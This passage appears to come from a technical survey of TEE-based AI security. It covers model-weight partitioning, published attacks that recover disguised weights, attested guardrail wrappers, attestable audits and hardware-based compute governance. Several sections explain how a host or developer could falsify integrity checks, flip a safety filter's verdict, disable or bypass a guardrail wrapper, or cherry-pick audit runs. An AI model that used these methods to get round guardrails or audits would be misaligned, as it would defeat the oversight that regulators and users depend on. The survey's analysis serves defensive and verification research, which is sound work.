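| Maverick, with masks | Yes | Yes | User's computer or a trusted GPU |

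Moving the trusted role to the user also changes which policies the system can enforce. The user can check that a server ran the model it advertised, but a model owner can't impose the filter rule on the user. With masks, the user's own computer computes the filter's verdict and can ignore it. To enforce rules on both the user and the host, the owner still needs a TEE that neither of them controls.

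## Keeping only part of a model's weights inside

Most of the systems in the previous section let the GPU read the model's weights, so they don't help a company that sells a model to run on its customers' own machines. The company doesn't need to hide the customers' prompts from them, but it doesn't want anyone to copy the weights.

The company could run the whole model in a TEE on the main processor, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can be up to 50 times slower. A GPU with confidential computing is much faster but expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090. Researchers have therefore tried to keep only the sensitive part of the weights in a TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU.

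Even a perfect TEE can't stop a customer from asking the model questions and training a second model on its answers, which is called a black-box attack. A partition therefore succeeds if the material on the GPU gives an attacker no help beyond those answers. The studies below assume that the TEE is sound and leave out hardware side channels.

### Three ways to divide the weights

The simplest designs keep chosen layers in the TEE. DarkneTZ protects the layers nearest the model's output. Others protect the first layers, or the 1% of weights with the largest values. All of them depend on the remaining weights being of little use on their own.

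Other designs disguise the large matrices before putting them on the GPU. Soter keeps some layers in the TEE and multiplies each of the others by a secret number, which the TEE later divides out. TSQP also rescales the weights. ShadowNet transforms and reorders the weights of image-recognition models, and TransLinkGuard shuffles the matrices of a language model. The TEE has the shuffle order, so it can arrange the data to match. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) claims black-box-level security with less than 0.01% extra work in the TEE for each protected layer.

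With TEESlice, a system by Zhang, Li and their colleagues, the owner starts from a public model, leaves its weights unchanged and trains small private additions called slices. Each slice takes the output of one layer and feeds a later one. The training program then removes the least important slices, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. In the designs above, the owner instead divides a private model after training it, when the private data have already influenced every layer.

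The slices stay in the TEE, and the GPU receives only public weights. As in Slalom, the TEE checks the GPU's results with Freivalds' test and masks the data it sends out, so the host can't see what goes into or comes out of a slice.

### What an attacker gains from a public model

Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public model and substitute its layers for the ones hidden in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps an attacker against five defences, using five image-recognition models and four data sets.

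The attacker combined the weights on the GPU with the public model, then trained the result on the protected model's answers to a few questions. In a second attack, membership inference, the attacker tried to tell whether a particular image had been in the private training data. The table gives averages for three of the models, and one example in which a ResNet18 model sorts small photographs into ten categories.

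| Defence | What stays in the TEE | Stolen copy's accuracy, black box = 1 | Stolen copy's accuracy, example | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.28 | 96% | 70% |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers | 4.28 | 92% | 70% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 94% | 67% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 88% | 64% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 90% | 63% |
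| Soter | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 93% | 58% |
| TEESlice | Private slices, nonlinear layers | 1.23 | 31% | 50% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |

ShadowNet's disguise made no difference on average, and the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights. The ratios are large partly because the black-box copy is so poor. It gets 20% right, where guessing would get 10%, and an attacker who could send more queries would improve it. But most of the stolen copies also come close to the unprotected model, which would be true even if the black-box copy were better.

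Putting more layers in the TEE helps, but it removes most of the benefit of the GPU. The four designs with an adjustable share needed an average of 82 to 95% of the arithmetic inside the TEE to bring model stealing down to the black-box level. The share was also hard to predict. When the TEE protected the last layers of one model, 39% was enough for two data sets, but the other two needed 100%.

### TEESlice's results

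TEESlice ran an average of 4.95% of the arithmetic in the TEE, with a range of 0.34% to 12.5%. In the main test, attackers' copies of models protected by TEESlice were somewhat more accurate than copies made with only black-box access, but a separate test with up to 30,000 queries found no statistically significant difference. Excluding one small model whose accuracy improved, TEESlice reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34% relative to the original models, and the largest loss was about three percentage points.

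It ran about 18 times as fast as a whole model in SGX, but more slowly than an unprotected GPU. The GPU's work took only 3% of the running time. The slices, the nonlinear layers and moving data back and forth took the rest.

Zhang and colleagues' 4.95% counts only the work done during a request. It excludes preparing the masks, which the model's provider or the TEE does beforehand and which takes as much work here as in Slalom.

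Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to language models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains small extra matrices. They report the same protection as keeping the whole model in the TEE. This suits a company whose private contribution is the fine-tuning, but not one that trained its model from scratch and so has no public base to give the GPU.

### Why cheap disguises leave a trace

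A TEE can disguise a weight matrix W before giving it to the GPU, but this saves work only if the disguise has some structure that makes it easy to remove, and an attacker can look for that structure too. The obvious disguise is to add a matrix R of random numbers to W. The GPU then multiplies the data X by W + R, and the TEE subtracts XR. Computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the GPU saves the TEE no work.

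Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, including Soter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard, are all special cases of one formula:

disguised weights = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered entries. L adds a mixture of a few shared vectors to each column. D stretches or shrinks each column, and Π reorders the columns.

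None of these steps hides the direction of the columns well. Suppose a public model has the column (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4). Multiplying by 5 gives (15.5, 20), which is longer but still points almost the same way as the public column. Moving the column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction either. S leaves most entries unchanged, and L affects only the few directions that its shared vectors span.

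Zhou and colleagues tested an attack based on this weakness on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy against each of five published disguises and against the full formula. By comparison, an attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91%, and one with only the public model and the same small amount of data reached 63%.

ArrowCloak, one of the five, was a 2025 attempt to hide column directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can detect the shared vector by looking at all the columns together. They matched at least 99.92% of the disguised columns to their public counterparts without querying the model. The classification models they rebuilt gave the same output as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of inputs.

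ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as "learning with errors", a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Liu and colleagues reply that the argument runs in the wrong direction, because the designers rewrote their own problem to look like learning with errors. A proof would have to show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve learning with errors.

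Using more shared vectors weakens the attack. In a test with a model that sorts text into positive and negative, the rebuilt copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time with 64 shared vectors, but only 48% of the time with 512, no better than random guessing. However, for the model's 768 × 768 matrices, removing the larger mask takes more computation than the multiplication that the GPU is supposed to take over. For each input vector, removing the mask takes 2 × 512 × 768 = 786,432 multiplications, while the GPU's work takes only 768 × 768 = 589,824.

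### Masks made from a few fixed vectors

TransLinkGuard also has to hide how the TEE shuffles the data, because a host that saw the data before and after the shuffle could work out the new order and undo the same shuffle on the weights. The TEE therefore adds a mask to the data before shuffling it, and later subtracts the mask's effect from the GPU's result.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the overhead of this for Llama 3 8B. They compared fresh masks with a shortcut like Talaria's, in which every mask is a random combination of ten fixed secret vectors whose effects the TEE has already computed.

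| | Fresh mask every time | Masks from ten fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the TEE, per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Time to compute a mask's effect, per layer | 70 milliseconds | 0.23 milliseconds |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

TEEs on phones and older desktops often have 128 MB or less, so a single layer's matrix wouldn't fit. TDX and SEV-SNP have enough memory, but the multiplication is still slow. The 187-second run used a single thread, so a server with many cores could probably reduce that time considerably. A designer would still have good reason to choose the second column.

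As with Talaria, such masks leave part of the data exposed. Suppose the TEE has two fixed vectors in three dimensions, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). If it adds a times the first to b times the second, the mask is

(a, b, 2a + 3b)

The third number in each mask is always twice the first plus three times the second, so all the masks lie in one plane. Adding a mask to any data (x₁, x₂, x₃) therefore doesn't change the value of x₃ − 2x₁ − 3x₂. In Llama 3, ten fixed vectors mask data with 14,336 dimensions, which leaves 14,326 dimensions uncovered.

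The host doesn't know the fixed vectors, but it can learn which subspace they span by observing enough masks. In simulations, Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secret shuffle in about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 101 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model matched the original's score on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE. Using more fixed vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer.

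Unlike the attacks on column directions, this attack doesn't need a related public model, so it also threatens models trained from scratch. It assumes that the host can choose the TEE's inputs. The researchers also tested their own version of TransLinkGuard, which included the shortcut.

With fresh masks, TransLinkGuard would resist this attack but lose much of its speed. Its claimed overhead apparently leaves out the computation that fresh masks require, since the matrix in question accounts for more than a quarter of a Llama 3 layer's multiplications. Fresh masks also wouldn't stop Zhou and colleagues' attack, which works on the shuffled weights themselves.

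The same shortcut breaks the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP. These systems insert test inputs with known answers among the real data, and Soter makes all its tests from ten fixed vectors. In the three-dimensional example, (4, 5, 23) could be a test, but (4, 5, 20) must be real data. A host that can tell tests from real data can answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. On the rented server, the administrator could change the filter's verdict from "flagged" to "pass" without failing a check. Freivalds' test doesn't have this weakness, because the TEE checks the real results against a secret vector that it never sends to the GPU.

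### SecureInfer and a newer disguise

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) use an enclave to protect the parts of a language model that they think an attacker could exploit most easily, including the attention projections and LoRA matrices. On a four-layer version of Llama 2, SecureInfer produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 with the whole model in the enclave and 17.40 on the GPU alone.

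The security test provides almost no evidence about the partition, because the attacker could only query the model and read its outputs, and never used the weights or data on the GPU. With the defence on, the share of tokens on which the attacker's copy matched the original fell from 83% to 56%. But SecureInfer also makes small random changes to the outputs, and since this attacker sees nothing else, those changes probably explain the drop. Nayan and colleagues don't explain how the enclave computes the effects of its masks, so it is unclear whether they use fixed vectors.

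Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns with each other and rows with each other. Against it, their own attack did no better on average than the black-box baseline. In one test, though, the attack's copy reached 67% accuracy and the baseline 51%, which may be noise or a remaining leak. They acknowledge that they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also defeated the attack it was designed to stop, but other researchers broke it a year later.

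### Evidence that would justify trusting a partition

A useful test gives the attacker everything the machine's owner would have, including the closest public model, the weights on the GPU, a record of all traffic with the TEE and full knowledge of the design. The attacker should also adapt the attack to the defence. The attacker's copy of the model should be no better than one trained on the same number of answers without any of that material.

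Passing such a test shows only that the known attacks fail. A designer can make a stronger case by showing that what the GPU receives would look the same whatever the private weights were. TEESlice comes closest to this, because its GPU weights are public and fresh masks hide the data. That argument fails if a programmer later replaces the fresh masks with mixtures of a few fixed vectors. The designer therefore has to specify where every mask comes from, and the published speed should include the time taken to make the masks.

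The model owner in the example trained the whole model, so every large matrix is secret and TEESlice doesn't apply. Attacks that compare disguised weights with a public model don't apply either, but that doesn't make the disguises trustworthy, because none of them has a sound proof. A confidential GPU costs more to buy or rent, but it doesn't require the owner to guess which weights an attacker doesn't need.

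## Proving to outsiders that a safety rule was applied

The model owner checks attestation evidence to decide whether to hand over its weights. Users, regulators and foreign governments may care more about whether the safety filter examined a particular request. A TEE can help them even if the model runs outside it, because the filter and the code that carries messages to and from the model are small enough to run in a TEE by themselves.

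### A measured wrapper around someone else's model

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves to outsiders that a safety rule was applied to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as web search. In their scenario, a developer runs an agent as a chatbot and claims that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checks what it does. The developer keeps the agent's instructions secret, so users can't see whether the filter runs.

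The solution is a wrapper, an open-source program that contains the filter and handles everything that goes into or out of the agent.

1. The developer starts the wrapper in an enclave, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its instructions stay secret.
3. A user sends a prompt, and the wrapper runs the agent under the filter's control.
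4. The wrapper obtains signed evidence that includes Hash(prompt, response).
5. The user recomputes this hash, checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the public code.

Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code, the evidence or the response in 210 trials, and the user's checks caught every change.

Jin and colleagues' prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust AWS. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3, the model that decides whether content is safe, both run outside the enclave. The wrapper reaches them over the internet, using OpenRouter for Llama Guard 3. The measurement therefore covers the code that calls Llama Guard 3, but not the model itself. The wrapper can check a service's certificate, but this identifies only the company, not the model it runs. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust these services.

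| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact-checking filter | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response to the same prompts | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing a proof | Not applicable | 98 ms | |
| Checking a proof | Not applicable | 5 ms | |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The enclave also needs a larger server because its whole software system has to fit in memory. That server costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would be enough without the enclave. The difference is about $131 over 30 days, which would be negligible for a busy service but might matter to a hobbyist.

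### A valid proof and an unsafe answer

The safety filter caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe cases it missed would still come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

Publishing the filter also helps a dishonest developer, who can test misleading answers in private until one passes. The developer's agent is another risk. It enters the enclave after the measurement, so if it can run commands there, it could switch the filter off without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text, such as instructions for the model, and no executable code.

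The scheme also allows a proof that hashes the response without the prompt. Users should refuse such proofs because they don't show which question was answered. A developer could ask whether a glass of water is safe, get the response "Yes, that is safe", and present the proof as if the response answered a different question.

### What forces traffic through the wrapper?

In the demonstration, users request a proof through the chat. The proof does not stop a developer from running a second copy of the agent without the wrapper and using it for everyone who never asks for a proof.

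The filter rule in the example has a worse problem, because the proof can protect a user from the operator but can't protect other people from both of them. A user who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to ask for a proof, and a dishonest administrator has no reason to offer one.

A proof becomes enforcement when only the wrapper holds something that the model or the agent needs. Secure key release can arrange this.

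| What only the wrapper holds | What it controls | How an operator could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for an outside model service | Requests made with that credential | Open a second account, or use a different model |
| Key to the encrypted weights | Use of those weights | Run a leaked copy |
| Key that authorises an action, such as a payment | That action | Get someone to issue a second key |

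The credential works only if the model service cooperates. If the developer owns the account and can create new credentials, they can use one to bypass the wrapper. The service would have to issue the credential directly to the attested wrapper and refuse the developer's other requests.

Holding the key to the weights gives the model owner more control, as long as the weights never leave protected hardware. The model must therefore run on a confidential GPU, which removes the saving from protecting only a small program.

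A second copy of the model defeats this control. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that anyone with a model's weights can run many instances at once. Attestation would still succeed on the approved server while the copy answered forbidden requests elsewhere. Anyone can already download a public model such as Llama, so restricting access to a key for its weights cannot enforce a safety rule.

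A small TEE wrapped around an outside model can keep control over an action even if someone copies the agent. For example, if a bank accepts payment orders only when they are signed with a key held inside the wrapper, a copied agent can still write a payment order but can't sign it. This is probably the best use of such a wrapper, although it doesn't help when the model's text is itself harmful.

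### Linking an audited model to the one that answers

A user may want to know how a model performed in a safety test and whether the same model is answering now. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use hashes to link the test results to the model in use. Their protocol also hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the model's provider, who might otherwise train the model on them.

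1. A TEE starts from a public image, creates an encryption key pair and attests the public key.
2. The provider checks this evidence and sends the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test program from tampering with the rest of the system.
4. The TEE signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
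5. Later, a second TEE fetches this record and loads the model for users. It stops if the model's hash doesn't match.
6. Each answer comes with evidence that links the prompt, the response, the model's hash and the audit score.

A user who gets a harmful answer can show this evidence to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the main processor, inside a Nitro Enclave. To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model, reducing the precision of its weights to four bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

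| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to references, out of 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the result for an ordinary processor without an enclave. An audit runs once for each version of a model, so this cost is tolerable for a small test. Answering every user this way would be far too slow. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, and the later B200 measurements suggest that it could be much lower.

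The protocol also lets a provider audit a quantised model and then serve the full one. The TEE that quantises the model signs the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other. But this doesn't show that they behave alike, and the full model answered more questions correctly. In an audit for a dangerous ability, the quantised version might fail a task that the full model can do. A regulator should insist on testing the version that users get.

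### Proving how a model was made

Property attestation extends the same idea to training. The TEE signs a statement that an operation turned certain inputs into certain outputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines such statements for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, quantising, testing and answering prompts. A verifier can chain them to learn, for example, that the model answering today was trained on a known data set and got a certain test score.

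Training data are often too large for protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host controls. If the records were hashed only once before training, the host could change them afterward, so PAL\*M hashes each record when the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. The system therefore turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime.

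Suppose the prime is 11 and three records have the values 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying them in any order gives 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the host changes the second record so that its value becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real prime has 2,048 bits, so finding altered records with the same result should be infeasible. Each record's value also depends on its position in the data set, so the host can't supply record 9 when the program asks for record 2 without changing the final result.

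PAL\*M was tested on Intel TDX with one H100 GPU. The baseline for these figures includes the overhead of TDX and the GPU's confidential mode.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model, GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Testing it on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
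| A chat with 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| The single-question test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide the added time by the new total, so their 66% for the single-question test means that it took three times as long. Hashing took 27 seconds in that test and only about a second more in the whole 50-question chat. This suggests that most of the hashing time went on the model itself. A server could hash the model once and reuse the result.

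The team also checked the protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws and found that it met its security goals. However, the check treats the processor and GPU as one trusted unit, and TEE.fail separated the two by forging processor quotes. Physical attacks are outside PAL\*M's threat model. PAL\*M leaves training across several machines for future work, so the system can't yet describe how a company trains its largest models.

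### Which runs reach the public?

Signed evidence shows that a run happened, but not how many other runs there were. This limit matters for the proposal in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). A public agency uses a language model to help score funding applications, but keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their submissions to them. For each application, a TEE signs a record that links the submission, the model, the rules and the score. An appeal board can then check that the agency used the declared version. Bicakci stresses that the record certifies the process, not the quality of the decision, which a human panel still makes.

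Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an official could have a model score an application five times and file the score they prefer. All five records would be valid. A model provider could do the same with audits, because the host controls the network and can stop an unfavourable result from reaching the log. The auditor could prevent this by approving each run in advance with a numbered token and treating a missing result as a failure.

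Outsiders also need to check what happened to the data before it entered the TEE. In Bicakci's design, software outside the TEE first removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model. This step could also remove a paragraph that would have helped the applicant. The record contains hashes of the document before and after this step, so an appeal board with the original file and the cleaning software can repeat the step and compare the hashes.

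### Evidence for a national regulator

Under the EU's AI Act, companies have extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. He rates 20 hardware measures, including TEEs that prove facts about training or testing. He considers TEEs a strong fit for national regulation and companies' voluntary commitments, but says they need more research before governments can depend on them.

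Ansari doubts that the largest training runs can be attested, mainly because he says confidential computing on GPUs doesn't support workloads spread over several GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same limit for the H100. This is out of date, since Asad and Grunseid have measured both serving and training on eight B200s with confidential computing turned on. A regulator could therefore ask for an attested test of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But their tests used one server, so Ansari's doubts about the largest training runs still hold.

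Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), rates measures that apply when people use a model. It puts attested inference two to three years away because the main model companies don't offer it to customers through their APIs. Ansari attributes this to their product decisions, not to missing technology. The rating looks cautious, since Meta and Apple already run attested services for consumers. Bicakci also describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes the policy for approved versions. Ansari left Azure out of his survey because he treats it as OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added.

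Besides using attestation, a national regulator can send inspectors, demand records and fine a company that lies. Attested tests would mainly spare companies from handing over their weights and make it harder to test one model and deploy another. They would also move some of the cost from regulators to developers, which Schnabl and colleagues count as an advantage.

### Treaties between states that distrust each other

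Verifying a treaty is much harder, because the state under inspection may control the building, the network and the staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure testing inside TEEs as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds none of his 20 measures adequate against a state that runs the model itself, though he considers three, including attestation, partly effective. These are one author's judgments. A second rater checked how ready seven of the measures were and agreed with him on five.

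Proponents argue that verification doesn't need to be perfect. Ansari compares verification to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to make cheating detectable. He adds that a state could take apart a few chips in a laboratory but could hardly take apart thousands. That argument is weaker for attestation, because anyone who extracts a single key can forge any number of quotes.

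A register of chips would partly restore the argument. Every forged quote would have to name a listed chip, and inspectors could ask without warning to see that chip and check it for an interposer. The register would also help with secret computers, since attesting what one machine ran can't show that a state has no others. To check for those, Ansari looks to chip registers, power monitoring and inspections of data centres.

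### Who holds the root keys?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and each controls the root key used to certify its chips. Another government might reasonably fear that the US government could order one of them to certify a fake chip, which outsiders would have no technical way to detect. A vendor could also refuse to certify another country's new chips, which would stop that country from proving its own compliance. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist any scheme that gives the producing countries this power.

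Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which evidence to believe. Someone faking a result would then have to compromise every system the parties trust. But each system receives the weights and the test questions, so a break in any one system exposes both. The approach also does little to reassure a government that distrusts the country where all the vendors are based.

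Ansari describes other proposals that would spread control more widely. Some researchers want security chips with open-source designs, which experts from any country could examine. Others would require several governments to approve a large training run before the chips could start it, but no detailed design for this exists. Under another proposal, the two sides would check training records on a neutral cluster of computers that both trust. They could choose and inspect that hardware together, and would depend less on a root key controlled by one side. But they would still need evidence that the records were complete.
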